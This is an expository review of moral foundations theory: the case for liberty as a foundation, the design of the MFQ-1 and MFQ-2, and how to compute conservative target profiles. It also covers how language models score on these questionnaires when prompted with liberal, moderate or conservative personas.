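In 2013, Graham and colleagues proposed five criteria for what counts as a foundation. A concern should be common in people's judgments of others, provoke automatic feelings, appear in many cultures, show signs of innate preparedness, and fit an existing evolutionary model.

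The evidence for liberty as a foundation is strongest when people judge others. Respondents read vignettes in which they imagined watching strangers, and they condemned liberty violations about as strongly as violations of the other foundations. For each liberty vignette the researchers kept, at least 60% of raters chose freedom as the main reason the act was wrong. But the researchers discarded vignettes below that threshold and listed freedom as a possible answer, so the figure doesn't show how often people think of freedom unprompted.

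The emotion usually linked with liberty is reactance, an angry resistance to restrictions on one's own behaviour. Libertarians in the 2012 study scored 3.40 on a reactance questionnaire, compared with 3.15 for liberals and 3.01 for conservatives. But someone can hate taking orders without caring much whether other people have to take them. Graham and colleagues also treat it as evidence for a foundation if a picture or a bumper sticker can trigger the reaction. The slogan "Don't Tread on Me", which Iyer and colleagues call a libertarian favourite, seems to do this, at least for Americans who know its history. Neither the slogan nor the questionnaire shows how quickly people react to the oppression of a stranger.

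The evolutionary model comes from research on small societies without chiefs. IDRlabs' *the liberty foundation*, a page on a personality-test website, summarizes the idea of a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which group members jointly criticize, shun or restrain anyone who tries to control them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed this idea in the 1990s, well before psychologists suggested liberty as a foundation.

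Suppose a bully takes one unit of food from each of 20 people, and the effort and injuries of stopping him would be as bad as losing 10 units. Anyone who stopped him alone would lose 10 units to save one. If all 20 acted together and shared this loss equally, each would lose half a unit to save one. But each person would do better still by staying home while the other 19 took the risk, so the group needs something that makes people join in. Shared anger at bullies could have done this, and groups whose members felt it would have been harder to exploit.

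This model supports only some kinds of liberty. It explains why people might resent a strongman, whether he is a king, a landlord or a rich hunter who refuses to share his meat. Groups that restrain dominant members tend to be fairly egalitarian, so the model fits a concern for equality at least as well as a right to unlimited wealth.

How widely liberty is valued across cultures is harder to judge. People in small societies resist bullies collectively, which counts in favour of liberty but is weak evidence that people there also value the freedom to live unconventionally. Everyone in the libertarian study grew up in the United States. Iyer and colleagues only predict that similar people exist elsewhere, for example among supporters of Germany's Free Democratic Party, and Germany is not very different culturally from the United States.

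The evidence for innate preparedness is the weakest. Researchers would want to see concern about domination in young children, or something like it in other primates, which is the kind of evidence Atari and colleagues cite for equality and proportionality. High reactance scores among adult libertarians can't substitute for such evidence. Reactance may lead people to libertarian ideas, but holding those ideas may also lead people to describe themselves as harder to push around.

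Another objection is that liberty may be a principle about when to enforce moral rules, which would make it different in kind from the other foundations. Iyer and colleagues quote the libertarian politician Ron Paul, who opposed a ban on online gambling but did not dispute that gambling might be immoral. For him, liberty determined whether the government could act on that judgment. Liberty could still be a foundation, because people can also be outraged by coercion itself. But someone with a high liberty score may condemn the same acts as everyone else and disagree only about whether the government should enforce that judgment.

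None of these weaknesses rules liberty out as a foundation, since the theory's founders accepted purity without much evidence from other primates. Liberty in the sense of resisting domination has support on most of the criteria. Economic liberty better identifies libertarians, but it has little support beyond the fact that libertarians and conservatives endorse it.

### Why the MFQ-2 has no liberty scale

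Atari and colleagues mention liberty among the limitations of their work. They write that psychologists have no measure of it that is valid across cultures, and that researchers haven't agreed on whether it is a foundation.

This describes the situation more than it explains their decision, since Atari and colleagues were writing and testing items in many countries themselves and could have tried to produce the missing measure. In their discussion of limitations, they don't explain why they developed measures of equality and proportionality but not of liberty. They call their six foundations the most economical model given current knowledge, but that justifies leaving out a scale only if it adds little to the others, and a liberty scale seems to add a lot for libertarians.

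The 2012 results suggest a practical reason for leaving liberty out. Economic and lifestyle liberty correlate so weakly that a single six-item scale would have had to favour one or mix the two. Lifestyle liberty also had a reliability of only 0.60, compared with 0.81 for economic liberty. Two good scales would have required many new items and raised the number of foundations to eight. This may have influenced Atari and colleagues, but they don't mention it.

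### What goes missing without liberty

Suppose Nora is a libertarian and Erik is a secular social democrat. Neither is patriotic, deferential or religious, so both average 2 on loyalty, authority and purity on the MFQ-2's 1–5 scale. Both dislike cruelty and score 3.5 on care. They differ only on the two fairness scales, equality (Erik 4.5, Nora 1.5) and proportionality (Erik 3, Nora 4).

These scales separate them, so the MFQ-2 handles this pair better than the MFQ-1 might have. But Nora could have the same six scores as Marta, who thinks talented people should run society. Marta wants the state to set salaries by performance, confiscate large inheritances and ban gambling because it wastes talent. Nora would regard this programme as tyranny. Proportionality can't stand in for liberty, because someone who wants rewards to match merit may be happy to use force to make them match.

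Most real libertarians would differ from most social democrats on care as well, if the 2012 pattern holds on the new questionnaire. Iyer and colleagues warn that libertarians appear amoral on standard questionnaires because they score low on nearly every scale.

A language model that denies having feelings can also score low on every foundation. A researcher trying to steer a model toward libertarian views could see every score except proportionality fall and count this as success, even though the model might only have become less willing to endorse anything. To tell the difference, the researcher would need to add liberty items and check that those scores went up.

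### Honour, ownership and other candidates

Besides liberty, Atari and colleagues name honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as candidate foundations. The case for honour draws on research in Iran by Atari, Graham and Dehghani, who studied *qeirat*, a Persian term for the duty to protect and defend one's female relatives, partner, wider family and nation. People who valued *qeirat* also tended to score high on loyalty, authority and purity, so *qeirat* may be a local combination of those three foundations.

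Ownership has support from outside the theory, since Curry and colleagues include property among their seven kinds of morality, along with bravery and family but not purity. A separate ownership scale might take over part of what the economic liberty items now measure, because someone who cares little about freedom in general can still believe that a business owner's wealth is hers to enjoy. Graham and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they didn't know how many foundations there were, and that there might be 74, 122, 27 or only five.

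## What does a conservative moral profile mean under each version?

A researcher who wants a model to answer like a conservative can try to match the average scores of a group of conservatives, reproduce the gap between conservatives and liberals, or follow a rule of thumb from the theory, such as "raise the binding foundations". These targets can require very different, sometimes opposite, changes in the same model. The MFQ-2 complicates the choice further because, among people, lower equality and higher proportionality scores predict a position further right about as strongly as higher loyalty, authority and purity scores do.

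### Conservative averages on the MFQ-1

The table gives average MFQ-1 scores, on the 0–5 scale, for two samples of American conservatives. One is the YourMorals.org sample that Iyer and colleagues analysed. The other comes from *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), in which 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives recruited through Project Implicit answered an early form of the questionnaire. That paper reports the relevance and judgment halves separately, and the table averages the two. The last column shows how participants in that study answered when asked to respond as a "typical conservative".

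| Foundation | YourMorals conservatives | Gap from liberals | Project Implicit conservatives | Gap from liberals | Imagined "typical conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.03 | −0.65 | 3.21 | −0.56 | 2.59 |
| Fairness | 3.02 | −0.74 | 3.08 | −0.69 | 2.42 |
| Loyalty | 3.12 | +0.98 | 2.52 | +0.30 | 3.04 |
| Authority | 3.32 | +1.20 | 3.23 | +0.82 | 3.75 |
| Purity | 3.00 | +1.63 | 3.03 | +1.05 | 3.56 |

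The two groups of conservatives agree closely except on loyalty, where they differ by 0.6 points. The gaps between conservatives and liberals differ more, and the loyalty gap is three times as large on YourMorals.org. Graham and colleagues note that their sample had more "slightly conservative" people than a representative one would, which probably explains some of the difference.

The main difference between liberals and conservatives depends on which half of the questionnaire is used. In the relevance half of the Project Implicit data, conservatives scored on average 0.62 points lower than liberals on care and fairness and 0.41 points higher on the binding foundations. In the judgment half, the care and fairness gap was about the same, but the binding gap was 1.03 points. The relevance half alone would suggest that moving toward a conservative profile mainly means lowering care and fairness,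 while the judgment half would suggest that it mainly means raising the binding foundations.

People's image of a typical conservative is a poor steering target because it exaggerates how much conservatives differ from liberals. Averaged over both halves of all five scales, people imagined a gap of 1.34 points between typical liberals and typical conservatives. The real gap was 0.68, and even people at the two ends of the political scale differed by only 1.00. Liberals made the largest errors, greatly underestimating how much conservatives care about suffering and fairness.

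### Four sets of changes for one model

Suppose a model scores 4.5 on care and fairness and 2.5 on the three binding foundations. These numbers are invented, but Gemma 4's unsteered profile in the Norwegian study had roughly this shape. The table uses the YourMorals.org averages to show how much each score would have to change to meet different targets. The theory's rule of thumb has two rows because there are two versions of it.

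| Target | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the average conservative | −1.47 | −1.48 | +0.62 | +0.82 | +0.50 |
| Add the conservative–liberal gap | −0.65 | −0.74 | +0.98 | +1.20 | +1.63 |
| Raise the binding foundations by a point | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Weight all five equally, same overall average | −1.20 | −1.20 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

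Matching the average mostly means lowering care and fairness, while adding the gap mostly means raising purity. If x is the model's profile, c the conservative average and l the liberal average, the required changes are

match the average: c − x

add the gap: c − l.

These are equal only when x = l, that is, when the model starts with the average liberal's scores. If the model starts lower, they can point in opposite directions. For example, if a cautious model scores only 2 on care, matching the average conservative means raising care by about a point, but adding the gap means lowering it by 0.65.

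The rule of thumb is less specific. "Raise the binding foundations" doesn't specify how far to raise them or whether care and fairness should stay where they are. "Weight all equally" doesn't set a level, so a model could satisfy it by scoring 1 on everything or 5 on everything.

Equal weights describe the YourMorals.org conservatives quite well, since their five averages all lie between 3.00 and 3.32. One of the three clusters that Iyer and colleagues found had a similarly even profile. About three quarters of the conservatives fell into it, but they made up only 44% of its members. The rest included moderates, liberals and libertarians, so an even profile is weak evidence that a person is conservative.

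A close match to the conservative profile is even weaker evidence of conservatism in a model than in a person. A model that answers 3 to every MFQ-1 item is only 0.34 points from the YourMorals.org conservatives in straight-line distance, while the real conservatives in the Project Implicit sample are about 0.6 points away. Before claiming to have reached this target, a researcher should check that the model's answers vary sensibly from item to item and that it passes the attention checks.

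### How close is close enough?

For a model with profile x and a target c, the straight-line or Euclidean distance on the MFQ-1 is

d_E = √[(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (x₅ − c₅)²].

On the MFQ-2, the sum has six terms. A one-point error counts the same on every foundation and in either direction, regardless of how common a one-point difference is among people.

The Mahalanobis distance d_M, whose square Andersen and Dichas used, takes this into account through the human covariance matrix Σ. It is easiest to see what Σ adds with only two scales. If the model misses by a standard deviations on one and b on the other, and the two scales correlate at r among people, then

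d_M² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

When r is zero, this is the straight-line distance measured in standard deviations. With the Norwegian correlation between loyalty and authority, a model one standard deviation too high on both has a d_M² of 1.2. A model one standard deviation too high on loyalty and one too low on authority has a d_M² of 6.1, although its straight-line distance is the same. Its d_M² is higher because few people combine strong loyalty with weak respect for authority.

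The covariance matrix also helps in judging how far a model is from the conservative average. If conservatives' scores on five scales follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances from that average will have a mean of 5, and only about 4% of conservatives will be within a distance of 1. A model at a distance of 2 is therefore about as close to the average as an ordinary conservative. A model that matches the average exactly is closer to it than almost any real person, so a researcher simulating a group of conservatives should want their profiles to vary around the average.

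The choice of people for Σ matters too. In a sample that mixes liberals and conservatives, part of the variation in purity is the political gap itself. If the standard deviation within each group is about 1 point, as it was among the Project Implicit conservatives, and the groups are of equal size and 1.63 points apart, the total variance is

1 + 1.63²/4 ≈ 1.66.

If the covariance matrix Σ comes from a mixed sample of liberals and conservatives, an error on purity alone adds only 60% as much to the squared distance as it would if Σ came from conservatives. The mixed matrix underweights the errors that separate a liberal from a conservative, so Σ should come from conservatives when the target is conservative.

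Noise can change these distances a great deal. Atari and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to compare men and women on the MFQ-2, then corrected it for small samples and unreliable scales. The correction lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 in France and raised it from 0.56 to 2.13 in Mexico. With samples of about 200 people, a small difference between two models' distances probably means very little.

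### The missing averages for the MFQ-2

A researcher who wants a model to match the average conservative on the MFQ-2 would have to calculate that profile from the public data. In the main validation study, Atari and colleagues report averages by country and religion but not by political group. Their supplement plots every foundation against political position in each of the 19 countries, but has no table of averages. Calculating a separate profile for each country would be better, because national averages on purity differ by up to 1.68 points, and a pooled "conservative" profile would partly depend on which countries supplied the conservatives.

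For the two fairness scales, the published curves allow an estimate of the gap between people two points left of centre and people two points right of centre on the 10-point political scale. If the curves treat the centre as zero, the squared terms cancel, and the change from left to right is −0.06 × 4 = −0.24 points for equality and 0.05 × 4 = +0.20 for proportionality. Each is between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, so even reproducing this gap faithfully would be a small change.

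Converting the MFQ-1 averages isn't a safe substitute. The obvious method is to stretch the 0–5 scale onto the 1–5 scale with

y = 1 + 0.8x,

but the response labels and the items differ as well. The first round of testing for the MFQ-2 offers a check, because the same 494 Americans answered the MFQ-1 and nearly all the statements that later made up the new scales. The table compares their converted MFQ-1 averages with averages calculated from the item results in Atari and colleagues' supplement. It leaves out loyalty, since several loyalty items later changed their wording.

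| MFQ-1 scale | Average (0–5) | Converted to 1–5 | Average on the later MFQ-2 items (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.70 | 3.96 | 4.07 |
| Fairness | 3.59 | 3.87 | 2.67 (equality), 3.80 (proportionality) |
| Authority | 2.67 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| Purity | 2.23 | 2.78 | 2.41 |

The conversion is off by only about a tenth of a point for care and authority, more than a third of a point for purity, and 1.2 points for equality. The equality error is several times the political gap just estimated, so a model steered to a converted fairness score would be far more egalitarian about income than these Americans were. Even where the averages match, individuals may rank differently on the two versions, as the modest correlation between the old and new care scales suggests.

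### Two ways to move right on the MFQ-2

The following example is illustrative arithmetic, not an experiment. Steering A raises loyalty, authority and purity by one point each. Steering B lowers equality by one point and raises proportionality by one point. The coefficients from the 19-country study, which predict where people place themselves between left and right on a 10-point scale, give

A: 0.24 + 0.55 + 0.13 = 0.92

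B: 0.57 + 0.30 = 0.87.

If the errors in the coefficients are independent, the standard errors are about 0.13 for A and 0.09 for B, so the difference of 0.05 is well within the error. The two methods change entirely different foundations and produce profiles √5 ≈ 2.2 points apart, but someone who judged them only by predicted politics would call them equally good.

A and B would look very different on a questionnaire with a single fairness scale. If fairness were the simple average of equality and proportionality, B would change it by (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. For the real MFQ-1 fairness scale, a rough calculation from its correlations with the two new scales gives a drop of only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. A researcher using the MFQ-1 would probably report that A made the model more conservative and that B had no effect.

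One limit of the predicted shifts is that the 19 countries don't include the United States, where most steering targets come from. American evidence also suggests that part of B's shift may be too large. According to *Liberals and conservatives have different views on equity* (2019), a press release about a study of Americans, political leaning is less closely linked to proportionality than to equity, used there to mean distributing resources according to need and where people start. If proportionality had no link to American politics, B's shift would be only 0.57.

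The coefficients are also averages over countries where "left" and "right" can mean different things. Each one describes a change in one score with the other five held fixed, but steering may change the others too. A one-point change is large, since the standard deviation of proportionality within a country is about 0.67. National averages run as high as 4.37 on a scale that ends at 5, so many models may not have a full point left to gain.

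Most importantly, the coefficients show that people with certain scores tend to place themselves further right at one moment. They don't show that changing someone's scores would change their politics, and a model that gives higher purity ratings need not change its answers about taxes or immigration. The 0.92 and 0.87 measure how much further right a *person* with the new scores would probably be than a person from the same country with the old ones.

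### Which conservative?

A corresponds fairly well to a traditionalist conservative, who wants to preserve religion, family and established authority, and B to a free-market conservative, who wants rewards to follow effort and the state to redistribute less. Atari and colleagues did not study these groups, but their mostly American respondents also completed some questionnaires on related attitudes.

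The table sums the standardized coefficients for predicting those attitudes from all six MFQ-2 scores. Here A raises each binding foundation by one standard deviation, and B lowers equality and raises proportionality by one standard deviation each. The results are also in standard deviations.

| Predicted change in | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | +0.99 | −0.04 |
| Preference for rewarding merit | −0.30 | +0.88 |
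| Support for redistributing income | +0.05 | −0.56 |

The two directions hardly overlap. Higher scores on the binding foundations predict much more authoritarianism, the nearest available measure of traditionalism, but slightly less enthusiasm for rewarding merit and no less support for redistribution. This is mainly because, with the other scores fixed, people who score higher on purity care less about rewarding merit (−0.22) and support redistribution more (+0.20). Using the rule of thumb to build a free-market conservative may therefore steer the model slightly the wrong way.

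The MFQ-2 separates the two types less cleanly than these figures suggest, because its items overlap with those in the questionnaires on authoritarianism and redistribution. Authoritarianism is also an unflattering stand-in for traditionalism, because it includes a wish to punish people who break with convention, which many traditionalists don't share. Many conservatives combine both outlooks, so their profile would need both A and B.

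On the MFQ-1, traditionalists should still stand out through their high binding scores. The MFQ-1 has no scale that identifies free-market conservatives. Those who aren't also traditional are likely to show at most a somewhat low fairness score, which can equally come from caring little about fairness of any kind.

A common summary score doesn't distinguish libertarians from political moderates, though the five separate MFQ-1 scores do. The summary score subtracts the individualizing average from the binding average. Among Iyer and colleagues' participants, it is −1.84 for liberals, +0.12 for conservatives and −0.99 for libertarians. The politically moderate Americans on the self-scorable MFQ-1 form score −0.88, almost the same as the libertarians, but the libertarians score lower than the moderates on all five foundations.

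A developer who counted libertarians as conservatives when averaging profiles would mix people who disagree about much of social policy. In the same data, 69% of libertarians and 21% of conservatives supported legal marriage for same-sex couples, while 59% of libertarians and 18% of conservatives thought abortion should be generally available.

The MFQ-2 should separate libertarians from traditionalists more clearly, since libertarians would presumably score low on equality and high on proportionality, as well as low on the binding foundations. This is a guess from their politics, because their published scores come from the MFQ-1. A secular free-market conservative would probably have much the same six scores as a libertarian, so a researcher would probably have to add the lifestyle liberty items to tell the two apart.

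## How do models score when told to be liberal or conservative?

Persona prompts can raise a language model's loyalty, authority and purity scores a good deal, but the resulting scores are often further from those of real conservatives than the researcher wanted. In one study, most models came closer to American conservatives when told to be moderate than when told to be conservative. This often seems to happen because the models score too high on every foundation, including care and fairness. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the MFQ-1.

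### Where models start

Costa and colleagues gave the MFQ-1 to 15 models released in 2024 and 2025. Without a persona, the models' average scores follow the same pattern as those of liberals but are slightly higher overall. The table compares this average and three of the models with American liberals and conservatives from YourMorals.org. The last column gives the straight-line distance from those conservatives' scores.

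| Profile (0–5) | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano (2025) | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.08 |
| Human liberals | 3.68 | 3.76 | 2.14 | 2.12 | 1.37 | 2.46 |
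| Human conservatives | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 3.00 | 0 |

The average model scores higher than the liberals on all five foundations. Its binding average minus its individualizing average is −1.92, almost the same as the liberals' −1.84. To match the conservatives, its scores would have to fall by more than a point on both care and fairness and rise by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each binding foundation.

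Individual models differ widely around the average, even when they come from the same company. GPT-4.1 would need to gain two points on purity, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano would need to lose half a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need to gain a point on care, whereas most other models would need to lower their care score.

Peter Kirgis found a similar lean with a different instrument in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, published in November 2025. He asked 21 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to Llama 4 Scout (2025), to rate 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For each vignette, he subtracted the average rating of a nationally representative sample of Americans from the models' ratings, then averaged the differences by foundation. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than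 the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong.

The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models, but on the MFQ-1 the average model's loyalty score is close to that of politically moderate Americans (2.67). Kirgis suggests that the gap arises because the loyalty vignettes often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly, but he did not test this explanation. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

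Kirgis also found that each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average. He had only one human sample, though, and capable models also tend to be newer and trained differently, so the cause could be something other than capability. A benchmark from the following year, *PoliticsBench* (2026), suggests that the lean hasn't disappeared. It scores political traits in role-play scenarios, and eight models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.3 on conservative ones. Deference to authority scored lowest of the traits reported, at 6.1.

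### Telling a model to be conservative

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that prompts could make a model show the moral foundations associated with known political ideologies. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, tried this on 12 openly available models from 2023 and 2024 and got much worse results.

Münker assigned personas with the short prompt "You are a politically and ethically Conservative", using "Moderate" or "Liberal" in the other versions. He had each model fill out the MFQ-1 fifty times under each of the three personas and fifty times without one. He then compared the scores with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples: the 1,613 participants in the first study of 2009, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans. He measured distance as the average absolute difference across the five foundations, on the 0–5 scale.

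Across all three samples, models told to be liberal scored an average of 0.67 points away from human liberals, and models told to be conservative scored an average of 0.97 points away from human conservatives. The sample of 7,226 Americans is the best reference for an American target, because the 2009 participants answered only the relevance items. The table shows how far ten of the models were from that American sample's conservatives under each persona.

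| Model | Told to be liberal | Told to be moderate | Told to be conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.14 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.29 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.21 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.73 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Qwen 72B | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
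| Llama 3 70B | 1.61 | 0.86 | 1.50 |

The conservative prompt came closest to real conservatives' scores for only two of these ten models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. For the other eight, the moderate prompt came closer than the conservative one, and for the two Qwen models the liberal prompt did too. Larger models weren't consistently closer. Llama 3 70B was the furthest from real conservatives, although it is newer than Llama 2 70B and has as many parameters.

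Münker reports distances without the scores behind them, but the distances contain a clue about what went wrong. For nine of the 12 models, the conservative persona was further from the American moderates than from the American conservatives by exactly 0.35 points. If a model's scores x are higher than those of both the moderates (m) and the conservatives (c) on every foundation, then

average of (x − m) − average of (x − c) = average of c − average of m,

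which is the same number for every such model. The likeliest explanation is therefore that these nine models, when told to be conservative, scored above real conservatives on everything. A fixed mixture of scores that were too high and too low would also produce a constant, so this isn't certain.

The prompt may have contributed. In the example Münker prints, the answer scale runs from 0 to 5, but the prompt tells the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5, so a model that followed the instruction could never strongly disagree.

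Münker also measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied between repetitions. The variance averaged 0.15 without a persona, 0.18 for liberal personas, 0.24 for conservative ones and 0.37 for moderate ones. The moderate average is high because of one model, Qwen 72B, although Münker suggests the cause is the ambiguity of the word "moderate". Without that model, moderate and conservative personas both average about 0.25.

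### Do models exaggerate party differences?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models stereotype the two American parties. They asked the models how relevant each MFQ-1 consideration is to "Republicans" or "Democrats", and how far each party would agree with each statement, but didn't ask them to play a role. The reference group was 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats who had answered the questionnaire for themselves.

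Jeoung and colleagues took their measure of exaggeration from research on human stereotypes. If R and D are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats on a foundation, they write the model's prediction for Republicans as

predicted R = (1 + γ)R − γD = R + γ(R − D).

A γ of 0 means the prediction is exactly right. Suppose Republicans average 3.3 on authority and Democrats 2.7. A prediction of 3.6 for Republicans overshoots by half the real gap, so γ is 0.5. A negative γ means the model placed Republicans too close to Democrats, or even on the far side of them.

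| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.13 | −0.27 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | −0.04 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.49 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | −0.44 | −0.49 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Two models from 2024 had the most extreme averages, 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the averages, Llama 2 70B looks almost perfectly accurate even though it exaggerated Republicans' loyalty and understated how far they differ from Democrats on care.

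Because γ is a ratio, a modest error can look enormous when the real gap is small. Combining the γ values with the published predictions gives the errors in points. GPT-4 placed Republicans too high by about 1.1 points on loyalty, 0.8 on authority, 0.5 on purity, and 0.2 on care and fairness. This resembles the pattern in Münker's distances, although GPT-4 was describing a party rather than playing a person, as Münker's models were.

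People make a different mistake from the models. In the 2012 study by Graham, Nosek and Haidt, they stereotyped conservatives as lacking compassion. GPT-4's simulated Republican is about as compassionate as a real one but far more loyal and obedient, which is closer to an exaggeration of how moral foundations theory describes conservatives than to the popular stereotype. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro came nearer to that stereotype, since they understated how much Republicans care about fairness by about half a point. None of the four models simply reproduces the answers of human conservatives.

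Jeoung and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate more than people do. Their evidence comes from policy questions in the American National Election Studies, such as whether government or private insurance should pay medical bills. On those questions, γ averaged 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. They had no human predictions for the MFQ-1.

The 2012 study partly fills that gap. Applying the same formula to its scores for real liberals, real conservatives and the imagined typical conservative gives a γ of about 1.1 for care, 1.0 for fairness, 1.7 for loyalty, 0.6 for authority and 0.5 for purity. The average is about 1.0, higher than the average for any of the six models. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and "typical conservative" isn't the same as "Republican". Still, there is no good evidence that models stereotype conservatives more than people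 do on moral foundations.

Warnings about stereotyping changed the models' answers. In the most successful version on the MFQ-1, Jeoung and colleagues showed a model its first answer and an explanation of the error, then asked it to revise. They scored the results with a second measure, κ, which is high when the answer that most distinguishes a party in the model's predictions is rare among its real members. For GPT-4, κ fell from 157 to 18, compared with 23 in the survey data. It fell less for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 72 to 53, and rose slightly for Llama 3 8B, from 19 to 21. A lower κ doesn't guarantee that the model's average has moved closer to the real one, which is what a steering target requires.

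### How far and how reliably do personas move the scores?

A persona prompt could fail because the model's answers barely respond to it or because they change from one run to the next. Costa and colleagues measured these separately, using their 100 general-purpose personas and ten answers to each question. If σ is the standard deviation of the repeated answers to one question under one persona, moral robustness is

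R = 1 / (average σ over all personas and questions).

For moral susceptibility, they first average the repeated answers, which leaves one score per persona for each question. If τ is the standard deviation of those scores across the personas, then

S = average τ over all questions.

R is high when a model gives nearly the same answer every time it plays a given persona, and S is high when its answers differ between personas.

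| Model | Robustness (R) | Average σ in points (1/R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 92.0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini (2024) | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano (2025) | 12.3 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) | 11.3 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
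| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast (2025) | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The most robust model scores 33 times higher than the least robust, but this ratio exaggerates the gap because R is a reciprocal, which magnifies differences between models whose answers hardly vary. Even DeepSeek V3's answers to a single question typically vary by only about 0.3 points, and averaging six questions into a foundation score removes much of that variation. Costa and colleagues also kept the models' output from varying much by using a low temperature of 0.1. In the OpenAI models where they varied the temperature, robustness fell quickly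 as temperature rose.

The company that made a model explained 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), but differences in susceptibility between companies were not statistically significant. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, and that susceptibility comes mainly from the text that all the companies train on. The inference about robustness is plausible, but companies also differ in their data and model designs, and the study did not test the effects of post-training, data and design separately. The inference about susceptibility rests on 15 models having similar scores, which could have other causes.

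Neither measure shows whether a persona is accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could play a conservative with almost perfect consistency and still answer differently from real conservatives. None of the results compares liberal with conservative personas, but one persona shows how far a model can move in a conservative direction. Averaged over the models, it scored 4.20 on care, 3.61 on fairness, 3.96 on loyalty, 4.58 on authority and 4.40 on purity. The binding scores rose by between 1.4 and 2.5 points from the no-persona averages, while fairness fell by only 0.8 and care didn't fall. These scores are higher than those of the YourMorals.org conservatives on every foundation. Their straight-line distance from the conservatives is 2.44 points, slightly further than the average model with no persona.

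Fairness also moved less than the questionnaire as a whole in all 15 models, and care moved less in 13 of them. This may be partly because both scores start near the top of the scale and have little room to rise. But matching human conservatives requires lowering them, and they had plenty of room to fall. A prompt that only mentions tradition or order may leave care and fairness unchanged.

### Personas on the MFQ-2

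The largest set of persona scores on the MFQ-2 comes from Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli's *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026). They chose ten traits from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride and trust in other people, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B (2025) write a persona for each of the 93,312 combinations of trait levels. The model then answered the MFQ-2 as each persona. Both this paper and Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), on cultural bias in multilingual models, concern culture more than political sides.

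No persona was labelled liberal or conservative. Materialism was the trait that best predicted both kinds of fairness. In this research, the term means putting economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. The scores are on the 1–5 scale.

| Persona | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Proportionality minus equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 4.14 | 1.81 | 4.82 | 3.00 |
| Mixed | 4.68 | 2.44 | 4.51 | 2.07 |
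| Post-materialist | 4.82 | 2.76 | 4.19 | 1.44 |

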